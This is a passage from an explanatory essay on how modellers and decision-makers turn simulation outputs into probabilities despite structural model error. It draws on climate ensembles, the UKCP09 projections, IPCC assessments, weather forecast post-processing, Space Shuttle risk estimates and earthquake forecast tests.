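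Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accept that a small change in a model's structure sometimes has large effects on its predictions, but doubt that the theorems show this to be common. They first distinguish a lack of structural stability from sensitive dependence, in which small differences quickly grow into large ones. A frictionless pendulum, for example, is structurally unstable, because any friction at all makes its endless swing die away. Yet if friction shortens each swing by 0.1%, the frictionless model is only 1% wrong after ten swings. *Climate modelling and structural stability* likewise observes that "sensitive dependence" needs a precise definition both for starting conditions and for structure.

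They also argue that topological results like Smale's do not show how common instability is. Smale proved that the stable systems are not *dense*, meaning that they do not come arbitrarily close to every system. Some region must therefore contain only unstable systems, but it could be very small. Density is also a poor guide to frequency. Fractions are dense on the number line, yet a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction.

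The last two objections concern the pond example. Nabergall and colleagues consider the logistic map the wrong kind of object for the argument. It updates the population once a week, while the equations behind climate models describe continuous change. It also cannot be reversed, because it sends different populations, such as 0.3 and 0.7, to the same value, 0.84, and Smale's theorem is about reversible maps. They add that the largest error in a single step is a poor measure of how close two models are. The original definition of structural stability requires the slopes of the equations to be close as well as their values. In the pond, the values differ by at most 0.005 but the slopes differ by as much as 0.08, so the forecaster's model is less close to the truth than the values alone suggest.

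Frigg and Smith replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail. They claim only that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can provide probabilities for decisions. The pond is a convincing example of such a limit, and it disproves the general assumption that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct probabilities. But the conditional claim doesn't settle how many models are unstable or how soon their errors become serious, and the critics have the stronger arguments on those questions. Determining whether a particular climate model is like the pond requires examining that model.

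The hospital manager can leave this dispute aside because the outbreak model is not chaotic, so small structural errors stay fairly small. If the real growth rate is always 0.001 higher than in the model, the city has about 5% more cases on day 50 than the model predicts. The manager's problem is that the model leaves out restrictions, an error large enough that it can ruin the forecast of even a stable model.

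### Treating an ensemble as a sample

Climate scientists often calculate probabilities from multi-model ensembles despite these problems, and Dethier defends the practice. If a single model gives a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C, that result alone does not indicate how far off it might be, but the variation among several models is evidence about the size of the error. Anyone who ignores this variation and relies on one model is, in effect, putting all their confidence in that model.

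Turning the variation into a probability requires an assumption about how the models relate to the truth, and Dethier describes two. The simpler is that the models' results are random draws from a population centred on the truth. The other is that the truth is itself drawn from the same population as the results. Suppose 25 models have an average sensitivity of 2.5°C and a standard deviation of 0.25°C. On the first assumption, the uncertainty about the truth is 0.25/√25, or 0.05°C, and there is a 95% chance that the truth lies between 2.4 and 2.6°C. On the second, the uncertainty is 0.25°C, and the chance that the truth lies in that range is only 31%. The modeller who had growth rates from twenty cities faced a similar choice between the spread of the cities and the standard error of their average.

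Dethier considers the second assumption more realistic, but concedes that real ensembles are not much like random samples from a population centred on the truth. Scientists therefore have to treat the resulting distribution as evidence to be interpreted, like a reading from an imperfect thermometer. For example, if ensembles regularly contain too few extremes, scientists can widen the distribution to compensate. Dethier says that whether they know these faults well enough to correct them is largely an empirical question.

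The best evidence for this approach comes from studies of what caused past warming. In simplified form, they use the equation

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + v

where Y is the observed temperature change and v is the climate's natural variability. Each X is the pattern of warming and cooling that climate models predict from one cause, such as greenhouse gases, and each β measures how much that cause contributed. Standard regression treats the patterns as exact, so mistakes in them distort the estimates of β. Newer methods use an ensemble to allow for uncertainty about the patterns. In tests on data where the researchers already knew the answer, these methods were more accurate and reliable than regressions that used a single model or the ensemble's average. The variation among models thus contains useful information, at least as one step in a longer calculation.

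Extreme outcomes are harder to assess from an ensemble. Some philosophers would treat each model's result only as a possibility, without assigning it a probability. Dethier answers that this would miss too much, because even ten models drawn at random have only a 40% chance of including one from the most extreme 5% of possibilities. A curve fitted to the ten results gives some probability to outcomes beyond all of them, but how much depends heavily on the type of curve. A normal distribution puts 0.13% of its probability more than three standard deviations above the average. Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, puts 0.69% there when scaled to the same standard deviation. Ten models are far too few to show which distribution is right.

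The philosopher Wendy Parker, one of the critics Dethier cites, has asked whose probabilities these are. Stainforth and colleagues found a sensitivity above 8°C in 4.2% of their model versions, but they declined to offer a probability distribution, so the figure was not even their own credence. Someone can adopt a distribution fitted to a multi-model ensemble as their credence only if they accept the assumption about how the models relate to the truth and have allowed for the errors the models share.

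## Allowing for what the model leaves out

People who know that a model has structural error usually keep using the model and add an allowance for the error to its output. The probability they report then depends partly on that allowance.

### A term for the error

The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, put the gap between model and world into the equations. In the form most people now use:

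real value = f(x, θ\*) + δ(x)

measured value = real value + e

Here f is the model, x is the situation (such as the day of an epidemic), θ\* is the best set of parameter values, δ is the structural error, called the *discrepancy*, and e is measurement error. Since nobody knows δ, the modeller gives it a probability distribution and adds a random draw from it to the result of each run.

Suppose the modeller in the outbreak example applies this to the logarithm of the number of cases on day 50. If δ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that the real number is between 0.37 and 2.7 times the model's. The probability of a surge stays at 58%, because δ moves about as many runs above the threshold of 10,000 cases as below it. But the probability of more extreme outcomes changes. No run exceeds 181,000 cases, yet with the discrepancy there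 is a 1.6% chance of more than 500,000.

The hospital manager's decision depends more on the direction of the model's error than on its size. If the modeller thinks the model usually predicts too many cases, and gives δ a mean of −1 instead, the probability of a surge falls to 38%, and the manager should keep the overflow ward closed.

Data on the epidemic may not reveal that direction, because a wrong parameter value and a discrepancy can explain the same measurements. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, show this with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. Their model says that work equals effort times efficiency. The machine's true efficiency is 0.65, but its losses grow with effort, so at an effort of 4 it delivers a sixth less work than the model predicts at that efficiency. Fitting the model to eleven precise measurements at efforts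 up to 4 gives an efficiency of about 0.56, with a standard error of about 0.001. More measurements would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

This analysis assumes that the discrepancy between the model and reality is zero. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan also tried allowing for a discrepancy while assuming little about its shape. Their predictions were good within the range of the measurements, but they still did not recover the true efficiency. They recovered it only when they built in realistic knowledge about the losses, such as the fact that losses are zero at zero effort. A modeller without such knowledge has no safe default assumption about the discrepancy, and a forecast often has to go beyond the range of the data.

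### The UK's climate projections

The most ambitious use of a discrepancy term is probably UKCP09, the climate projections that the British government published in 2009 to help planners adapt. They give probabilities for squares 25 km wide, up to the end of the century. With medium emissions, the central estimate of summer warming by the 2080s in parts of southern England is 4.2°C, with a 10% chance of less than 2.2°C and a 10% chance of more than 6.8°C.

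*UK Climate Projections science report* (Murphy, Sexton and colleagues, 2009) explains how the Met Office produced these numbers. Researchers there ran one climate model a few hundred times, mostly in a version with a simplified ocean, varying the parameters that control the atmosphere and the land surface. They then trained an *emulator*, a statistical formula that estimates what the model would produce for untried parameter values. They used it to sample a million combinations of values and gave more weight to those that better reproduced the past climate. After two rounds of selection, they had 10,000 equally likely samples.

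To set the discrepancy, they had to estimate how far their model's best version would be from the real climate, both now and in the future. They used 12 other climate models as stand-ins for reality. For each one, they searched for the parameter values that brought their own model closest to it and recorded the remaining difference. They repeated each search from four random starting points, which gave 48 differences. The average of these became the mean of the discrepancy, and their variation determined its spread. Their own model tended to predict drier summers than the others did, so adding the mean discrepancy reduced the projected loss of summer rain over much of the country.

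Murphy and colleagues define a probability as a measure of how strongly the evidence supports an outcome, given current understanding and their method. A 10% probability of warming below some level means that "we are 10% certain" that warming will stay below it, not that 10% of future climates will, since there will be only one. These probabilities are therefore credences, but they depend on the method and on an emissions scenario. Murphy and colleagues publish separate probabilities for low, medium and high emissions but don't say how likely each scenario is, so a planner who wants one overall credence has to supply the scenario probabilities.

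### Errors that all the models share

Frigg, Smith and Stainforth object in *An Assessment of the Foundational Assumptions in High-Resolution Climate Projections* that differences between models cannot reveal an error that all of them make. For example, all Newtonian models eventually mispredict Mercury's orbit, and comparing them with one another would never show by how much. Frigg and colleagues worry more that the UKCP09 distributions are in the wrong place than that they are too narrow. The outbreak forecast is in the wrong place in the same way if δ has a mean of −1 and the modeller assumes 0.

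The Met Office's scientists knew about this problem. Murphy and colleagues call their discrepancy a likely lower bound on the uncertainty from structural error. As an example of a shared fault, they note that climate models tend to produce too few of the stationary areas of high pressure that block Europe's usual westerly weather in winter. The 12 stand-ins were also less varied than 12 unrelated models would have been, since they included another Met Office model and two versions of the same Japanese one.

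The designers defend their method with several tests. They doubled and halved the variance of the discrepancy for future climate, dropped two coarse models from the twelve, and tried wider distributions for the parameters. The published method gives summer warming in Wales a 10% chance of exceeding 6.3°C. Under these changes, that threshold stayed between 6.1 and 6.8°C. They also compared their best version of the model with the observed climate. Its squared errors averaged about 0.3 of what they had allowed for, so a typical error was a little over half the expected size. A different method, which scales a model's projections to fit the warming already observed, gave similar results for the average temperature of northern Europe.

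These tests are evidence that no single choice drives the results, but none deals with a shared error in the response to future emissions. Changing the variance of the discrepancy does not change its mean. The check against past climate provides little evidence about the future, as the designers acknowledge, and scientists develop their models knowing what the past climate was. The other method used 17 versions of the same Met Office model, so its results could reflect that model's faults. Murphy and colleagues call the absence of a common bias an untestable assumption, because nobody has an obvious basis for estimating how large such a bias could be.

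Some of the criticism is weaker. Frigg and colleagues cite an earlier study of 53 versions of the model, whose results were on average 5 to 8 standard deviations from the observations across 32 climate variables. They conclude that the model is too far from reality for a discrepancy term to repair. But those standard deviations describe only the variation in the observations, and a model that misses by several of them is the kind that needs a discrepancy term. Such large misses do make it harder to believe that a simple correction will be enough.

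Their point about the input distributions is stronger. UKCP09 treats all values in the middle 75% of each expert's range as equally likely. One parameter is the speed at which ice falls out of clouds. Modellers could equally well use the time ice stays in a cloud, which is inversely proportional to that speed, so they face the same choice as between growth rate and doubling time. The designers tested flat distributions over the full range and over a range 15% wider, but not one that was flat in the inverse quantity.

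A referee suggested to Frigg and colleagues that the UKCP09 probabilities were never meant to be used directly in decisions. They reply that UKCP09 came with worked examples on overheating buildings and flood management, and that a projection that is true only inside the model cannot be fit for decisions. Murphy and colleagues recommend the projections for decisions about adaptation, and argue that planners' forecasts of population and the economy are no more robust. That is a reasonable argument for using the projections, but not for adopting their probabilities unchanged. Someone who takes the 10% chance of more than 6.8°C as a credence has to believe that the errors shared by all the models are negligible or cancel out, and the designers do not claim this.

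How far the probabilities can be trusted also depends on the projection. The designers have moderate confidence at the scale of a continent and less for a single grid square. They did not trust the distributions beyond the 1% and 99% levels and cut the samples off there, so a planner cannot use them to assess a 1-in-200 outcome. They published no probabilities for snowfall because the method had produced a noticeable chance of large increases, which came from the statistics and which the climate models did not support.

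### Weighting several models

Instead of correcting one model, a forecaster can average the probabilities from several:

P(E) = w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E) + …

The weights add up to 1, and in *Bayesian model averaging* Bayes' rule sets them. Suppose the first outbreak model gives a 58% chance of a surge, and a second, in which growth slows over time, gives 20%. With equal weights, the average is 39%. If the case counts so far are three times as probable under the second model as under the first, Bayes' rule changes the equal weights to 25% for the first and 75% for the second, and the average falls to about 30%.

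If neither model allows for a more contagious strain arriving in the city, that possibility does not affect either figure. More data will not fix this. Ten independent counts that each favour the second model by three to one would raise its odds from even to about 59,000 to 1, but those odds only compare it with the one other model considered.

It is doubtful whether the weights given to climate models are probabilities at all. Researchers often weight models by how well they simulate past climate and rescale the weights to add up to 1. In *Statistical problems in the probabilistic prediction of climate change*, a report on a workshop of statisticians and climate scientists, Stephenson, Collins and colleagues (2012) warn against reading such a weight as the probability that a model equals the real climate. That reading would require the models to be mutually exclusive and together cover every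 possibility, as the six faces of a die do, but nobody can say what climate "not this model" describes.

Weighting can also count the same idea several times. Climate models share code and evolve from earlier models, so Stephenson and colleagues compare them to species on an evolutionary tree. If one institute submits three similar versions of its model and another submits one, equal weights give the first institute 75% of the total weight. The forecaster can remove some near-duplicates, as UKCP09 did when it excluded two models too similar to others from the same institutes. This reduces the double counting but doesn't account for models nobody has built.

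### The chance that the model is inadequate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a repair that needs no second model. They were thinking about very small probabilities of very large disasters, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. A physicist may calculate that the chance is one in a billion, but the chance of a mistake in the calculation is surely greater than that. Let A stand for the model being adequate, meaning that its probability for this event is about right. Then

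P(E) = P(E|A) P(A) + P(E|not A) P(not A)

The term P(E|not A) is the *outside-model probability*, the credence one would have in the event if the model turned out to be inadequate.

Suppose a model gives a disaster a probability of 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the model is inadequate, in which case the probability of disaster is 5%. The overall credence is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. That is almost six times the model's figure, and about 85% of it comes from the case in which the model is inadequate.

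The calculation also shows that checking the model can lower the overall credence more than improving the system. If engineers improved the system until the model's probability fell to 0.001%, the overall credence would fall only to about 0.50%. If they instead checked the model thoroughly enough to reduce the chance that it is inadequate to 1%, the credence would fall to 0.15%.

Allowing for the chance that a model is inadequate usually matters less when the probability is in the middle of the range. If the hospital manager gives the outbreak model a 10% chance of being inadequate, in which case she would return to her original credence of 20%, her credence in the surge falls from 58% to 54%.

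Models of dangerous things sometimes fail in ways that no choice of parameters would have revealed. Ord and his co-authors cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. The designers had wrongly treated one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes as inert.

The formula follows from the law of total probability, so nobody can object to it as mathematics. The difficulty is in the outside-model probability. With the other two numbers fixed, it determines most of the answer:

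| Outside-model probability | Overall credence | Part that comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 85% |
| 50% | 5.09% | 98% |

A flaw in a safety argument does not make disaster likely. If someone found a mistake in the physicist's calculation, most people would still think the accelerator very unlikely to destroy the Earth. The outside-model probability should be the one we would assign without the model, based on the record of similar cases and general knowledge. For unprecedented events, there may be little of either.

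The word "inadequate" also needs a fixed meaning. If it covers every flaw, the model is almost certainly inadequate, but the outside-model probability is close to the model's own figure because most flaws hardly matter. If it covers only flaws that change the answer greatly, inadequacy is less likely, and the outside-model probability may be quite different from the model's figure. Either definition can give a sensible result, but combining the high chance of inadequacy from the first with a high outside-model probability from the second will badly overstate the risk.

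This use of "adequate" also avoids the earlier problem that a model everyone knows to be false should have probability zero. The manager can be certain that no epidemic grows at a constant rate and still think there is a 90% chance that the model's estimate of 58% is about right.

### Judgement about a range

The IPCC took a simpler approach in its fifth assessment, published in 2013. For global warming by the end of the century, it calculated the range that contained the middle 90% of the model results. In a scenario with very high emissions, this was 2.6 to 4.8°C above the 1986–2005 average. If the models were a fair sample of the possibilities, the real warming would have a 90% chance of falling in that range. To allow for uncertainties that the models did not cover, the IPCC called the range only *likely*, which it defines as a probability of at least 66%.

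Lowering the range's probability from 90% to "likely" can change the probability of extreme warming a great deal. Suppose the probabilities follow a bell curve centred on the range. If the range has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of more than 4.8°C is 5%, and the chance of more than 6°C is about 0.03%. If it has only a 66% chance, these become 17% and about 2.3%. But the IPCC said only that the probability was at least 66%, and did not say how much of the rest lay above the range, so a reader cannot get a credence in more than 6°C from the word "likely". The reduction from 90% also came from the experts' general judgement rather than a calculation.

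The IPCC attaches a second label to many findings, a level of *confidence* from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree. In the fifth assessment, a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C was likely, with high confidence, and one above 6°C was very unlikely (at most 10%), with medium confidence. The confidence level is not another probability, so multiplying it by the first would make no sense, but it is not obvious how a decision-maker should use it.

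*Climate Change Assessments*, by the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill (2017), suggests an answer. It represents a person's opinion by nested sets of probabilities, with more confidence in the wider sets. The higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence it requires, and so the wider the set one should use. Suppose the manager has medium confidence that the probability of a surge is between 52% and 60%, and high confidence only that it is between 30% and 75%. If an action makes sense when the probability is above 50%, she can use the first range and go ahead when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, she has to use the second range, which includes probabilities on both sides of 50%. She then also needs a rule for choosing when the probabilities favor different choices, such as preparing for the worst of them. On this account, the confidence label affects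 what she does but doesn't become part of a single credence.

In its sixth assessment, in 2021, the IPCC projected global temperature by combining model projections, adjusted to fit past warming, with its own estimate of climate sensitivity, which drew on several kinds of evidence. It adjusted the projections because some of the new models had warmed faster over recent decades than the real world. It called the resulting range *very likely*, meaning at least 90%. With very high emissions, this range was 3.3 to 5.7°C above the 1850–1900 average. The fifth assessment had a range of similar width, about 3.2 to 5.4°C on the same baseline, but called it only "likely". The sixth assessment still relied partly on expert judgement, but used it to estimate climate sensitivity, where readers can compare it with the evidence, rather than to lower the probability attached to the model range.

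### Numbers that no model supplies

Each of these repairs adds a number that no simulation run produced, such as the mean of a discrepancy or the chance that a model is inadequate. A critic can fairly object that this replaces a calculation with opinion, and that an analyst who wants a frightening or reassuring result can choose a number that produces it.

The usual reply is that leaving the number out still amounts to choosing a value for it. Leaving out a discrepancy term amounts to assuming that the discrepancy is zero. Averaging over five models gives zero weight to a sixth that nobody has built. Someone who adopts a model's 0.1% as a credence must either be certain that the model is adequate or think the event would also have a probability of 0.1% if the model were inadequate. When asked, people rarely endorse any of these assumptions.

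This reply works against anyone who treats the share of runs as a credence, but not against those who refuse to give a single probability, as Frigg and colleagues would prefer to do for local climate at the end of the century. They think a less detailed statement that people can trust is better than a precise one they cannot.

The critic is right that the added numbers need rules. An analyst should publish them separately from the model's result, so that readers can substitute their own, and should count each omission only once. If the manager has already lowered her credence from 58% to 41% because of possible restrictions, she should not lower it again by adding a discrepancy whose mean is negative because of those same restrictions.

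She may not need an exact number either. Suppose she has made no allowance for restrictions yet, and would return to her original 20% if the model proved inadequate. Her credence in the surge then stays above 50%, and the ward is worth opening, as long as she puts the chance that the model is inadequate below about 21%. She may find it easier to judge whether that chance is above or below 21% than to give it an exact value.

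## Checking a model's probabilities against outcomes

The hospital manager has so far had to judge the outbreak model by its equations and inputs, because it has no record of past forecasts. Suppose epidemiologists had run the same model at the start of many earlier outbreaks in similar cities and recorded the share of runs in which hospitals were overwhelmed, before the outcome was known. If hospitals were overwhelmed in about 58% of the outbreaks for which the model gave 58%, she has good reason to adopt that number as her credence, even though she knows the model is false. The comparison also reflects the effects of restrictions, changes in behaviour and badly chosen input ranges, so she can use it to estimate the whole gap between the share of runs and the right credence, but not to separate errors of structure from errors of input.

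If surges followed in only 40% of those outbreaks, she should use 40%. But the evidence condition still applies, so if some of those cities imposed restrictions and others didn't, and she knows which kind hers is, the frequency across all of them is no longer her best estimate.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To check whether a set of forecasts is calibrated, forecasters draw a *reliability diagram*. They group the forecasts by stated probability and plot each group's observed frequency against it. Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal. Suppose the outbreak model has this record:

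| Share of runs | Outbreaks | Surges | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The first point lies above the diagonal and the second below it, so the model is overconfident in both directions. Some of the deviation could be luck. If the true probability in the first group were 20%, there would still be about a 6% chance of 15 or more surges in 50 outbreaks.

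Calibration alone is a low standard. Someone who said 50% before every one of these outbreaks would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them ended in a surge, but would be no help in telling dangerous outbreaks from mild ones. The *Brier score* measures both qualities together:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is a stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The model scores 0.22. Replacing its 20% and 80% forecasts with 30% and 70% improves the score to 0.21, while forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25.

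The Brier score is *proper*, which means that forecasters expect to score best when they report what they believe. If your credence is p and you report q, your expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. Since 1992, weather centres have routinely run their models many times from slightly different starting conditions and derived probabilities from the resulting ensemble (Kocsis and Baran 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*).

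A simple way to test whether such an ensemble is wide enough is to count how often the real weather falls within its range. If the real weather behaves like one more member of a 20-member ensemble, it is equally likely to land in any of 21 places: below all the members, above all of them, or in one of the 19 gaps between them. It should fall within the ensemble's range 19 times out of 21, or 90.5% of the time.

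Lerch, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)*, applied this test to the German Weather Service's forecasts of wind gusts twelve hours ahead. The real gust fell within the range only 67.9% of the time. They then corrected the forecasts by *post-processing*, which replaces the 20 members with a smooth probability curve:

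centre = a₀ + a₁ × (ensemble mean)

log(width) = b₀ + b₁ × log(ensemble standard deviation)

For each weather station, the four coefficients were chosen to be those that would have given the best forecasts from 2010 to 2020, then tested on data from 2021 to 2023. A more elaborate version also used the model's forecasts of other variables and of the surrounding area.

| Forecast | Gusts within the 90.5% range | Average width of range | Error score |
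|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 67.9% | 3.9 m/s | 1.120 |
| Simple correction | 92.0% | 6.0 m/s | 0.972 |
| Correction with more inputs | 89.5% | 5.0 m/s | 0.878 |

The error score is the *continuous ranked probability score*, which adds up the Brier scores for the events "the gust is at most z" over every speed z. The simple correction improves it by 13% and the elaborate one by 22%.

Widening the range matters most for extreme weather. Suppose an ensemble's gusts average 15 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, and post-processing raises the standard deviation to 3 m/s, roughly the same proportional increase as the simple correction made to the German forecasts. If the gusts follow a bell curve, the chance of one above 20 m/s rises from 0.6% to 4.8%. In a 20-member ensemble drawn from the narrower curve, the raw share of runs with a gust that strong would usually be zero.

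The German Weather Service switched to a new model in February 2021, so nearly all the test forecasts came from a different model than the forecasts used to set the coefficients. The correction still worked, which is some evidence that a model's past record can remain useful after the model is updated.

AI weather models also need post-processing. Kocsis and Baran tested it at more than 9,000 stations and found that it significantly improved wind forecasts from both the physics-based and the AI ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In *Xaurora* (2026), which presents another AI model, post-processing improved the error score by up to 15% for air temperature, with the largest gains at short range, where the raw ensemble was most overconfident.

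All these corrections depend on past observations. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, withheld the observations from some German stations and applied corrections from other stations to their forecasts. In most settings, the corrected forecasts were still better than the raw ensemble. A hospital manager whose city has never had an epidemic could likewise use the records of other cities, if she thinks they are enough like hers.

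### The Space Shuttle

Spacecraft and nuclear reactors fail too rarely to provide a record like this, so engineers calculate their risk from their parts. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, or PRA, they draw event trees, which start from a mishap and branch according to whether each safeguard works. They also draw fault trees, which trace the failure of a safeguard back to combinations of component failures. They assign probability distributions to the uncertain failure rates and propagate them through the trees to get a distribution for the probability of disaster.

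As with the steps in Carlsmith's chain, the result depends on how failures are linked. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100 missions, both will fail together once in 10,000. If a single fault that disables both pumps adds another failure once in 1,000 missions, the risk of losing both is eleven times as high.

NASA's Space Shuttle shows that a run of successes is a weak test of such probabilities. The physicist Richard Feynman, who examined the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, reported that NASA's management put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, according to Big Think. The engineers' estimate was near 1 in 100, according to a news story on the space history site collectSPACE. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA's later director of shuttle operations remembered the agency's figure as 1 in 10,000. Management's figure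 probably did not come from a risk model. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explain in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that NASA's early safety assessments were qualitative and could not support a robust estimate.

The shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew: Challenger, on the 25th flight, and Columbia in 2003. With a risk of p per flight, the probability of two or more losses is

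1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135p(1 − p)¹³⁴

If the Space Shuttle's risk of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of at least two losses in its 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 10,000 it would have been about 1 in 11,000, and at 1 in 100 it would have been 39%. Two losses were therefore enough to discredit the managers' figure, whether it was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000.

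The 24 successful flights before Challenger gave little support to the managers' estimate that the risk of failure per flight was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100. Each success is more probable under the lower figure by a factor of 0.99999/0.99, and over 24 flights these factors multiply to 1.27. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should have raised their probability for the managers' figure from 50% to 56%.

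How many loss-free flights would show that the risk is 1 in 1,000 and not 1 in 100? Suppose we ask for a likelihood ratio of 20, which turns even odds into a credence of 95%. Then

(0.999/0.99)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln(20)/ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331

It would take about 330 shuttle flights without a loss to favour a risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight over 1 in 100 by a likelihood ratio of 20. At the shuttle's average rate of about four and a half flights a year, that would take more than seventy years. Even if the risk were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 28% chance of at least one loss in that time, and one loss divides the likelihood ratio by ten. Favouring 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 by the same ratio would take about 3,300 flights without a loss.

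Proper scores also do little to reveal errors in small probabilities. If the true risk is 1 in 100, a forecaster who always says 1 in 1,000 has an average Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one who always says 1 in 100, despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

### Estimates made afterwards

The 2009 space shuttle PRA by Hamlin and colleagues gave an average risk of loss of 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They note that this agrees well with the two losses in the 129 flights flown by then, or 1 in 65. The agreement is weak evidence, because two losses in 129 flights are compatible at the 95% level with any constant risk from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 18. The PRA also described the shuttle as it was in 2009, after many repairs, while the two losses came from earlier and more dangerous versions. And its analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model.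 Marzocchi and Montanari (2026) call agreement with data that went into a model *consistency*, and reserve "calibration" for agreement with independent data. A flawed model can pass a consistency test because its builders made it fit the data.

NASA later used its PRA to estimate the risk of earlier flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) puts the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12, while collectSPACE's story gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell mainly after the accidents had shown what to fix. The estimated risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then hit the shuttle.

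The retrospective risk figures for the early shuttle flights are also model results, and nobody can fly those missions again to check them. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 successes before Challenger would have been only 8%. That doesn't refute the 1 in 10 figure, but it is a reason not to treat it as the true risk when judging the earlier estimates.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the space shuttle's risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have given at the time, because the assessment would have missed or underrated the faults that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia. They find that this ratio was initially about 3 for the Atlas rocket, 10 for the Soyuz family, and 1 for Delta, whose builders had already replaced the unreliable parts of an older rocket. For nuclear power,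 they compare a pioneering PRA's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years with three melts in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, a ratio of 4.

Ratios like these give the method a track record when a particular system has none. Someone with a PRA of 1 in 300 for a new rocket might multiply it by 3 to 10 and get a credence between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30. The ratios provide some evidence for the outside-model part of a credence, which otherwise rests on judgement alone, but that evidence is limited. Benjamin and colleagues chose programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, which tends to raise the ratios. The nuclear PRA covered American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere. Even if its estimate had been right for the whole world, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more core melts.

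### Events that happen once

The manager's epidemic will happen only once, but she can check the model's predictions along the way. As the example of the falling growth rate showed, a model can match the count on day 20 and still be far off on day 50. A correct early prediction supports the model's final prediction only against rival models that would have got the early one wrong. A model in which the mayor imposes restrictions on day 25 predicts the same count on day 20, so the day-20 count doesn't change the manager's odds between the two models.

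A model that predicts several variables correctly has not necessarily passed several independent tests. Allen and colleagues, in *Model error in weather and climate forecasting*, point out that a climate forecast that gets the rate of warming wrong up to 2020 will probably still be wrong in 2050, and that a forecast that underestimates the temperatures of an extreme El Niño will probably underestimate its rainfall too. Because such errors are linked, comparing many variables is in effect a single test. They add that different physical processes may matter for events of different sizes, so a system with a good record on ordinary storms may fail on a once-in-a-century one.

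In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models using next-day forecasts that computers had issued automatically between 2007 and 2018. The models forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 and above, of which California had 597 in that period. For 20 of the 21 models, the total number of earthquakes was consistent with the forecasts. Yet every model available at the time predicted too few earthquakes for the days on which four of the major sequences began, including one with a magnitude 7.2 earthquake. These results support using the models to forecast the total number of moderate earthquakes, and often aftershocks once a sequence is under way, but they don't support relying on a low probability just before a large earthquake, when people would most want to rely on it.

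In the same study, the results depended heavily on how much the test assumed earthquake counts vary. When Bayona and colleagues assumed that the counts vary as independent random events would, only two models passed. The 20 passes came from a test that allowed for the wider variation that clusters of earthquakes produce.

Modellers can also test a model on the past by running a *hindcast*, which starts the model from the conditions of an earlier year and compares the result with what followed. A hindcast is a fair test if nothing in the model depends on the later data. Modellers can withhold those data when they fit the parameters, but they usually know what happened when they choose the equations, as the designers of UKCP09 did. Because this knowledge can help a model succeed, a failed hindcast is more informative than a successful one.

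### Testing a whole set of models

When experts disagree about which model is right, a forecast may consist of many models with different probabilities. The usual tests of earthquake forecasts then examine one model or a weighted average, as *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) observes, and ignore the spread. The seismologists Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, propose a way to test the whole set. As Marzocchi and Montanari describe it, the procedure is roughly this:

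1. Choose a series of observations whose order doesn't matter, for example whether shaking at a site exceeds some level in each year. Such a series has a long-run frequency, though nobody knows it.
2. Take each model's probability for the event as an estimate of that frequency, and fit a distribution to the estimates.
3. Adopt the hypothesis that the true frequency is a draw from this distribution.
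4. Reject the hypothesis if the observed number of events would be very improbable under it. The truth then probably lies outside the whole set, which Marzocchi and Jordan call an *ontological error*.

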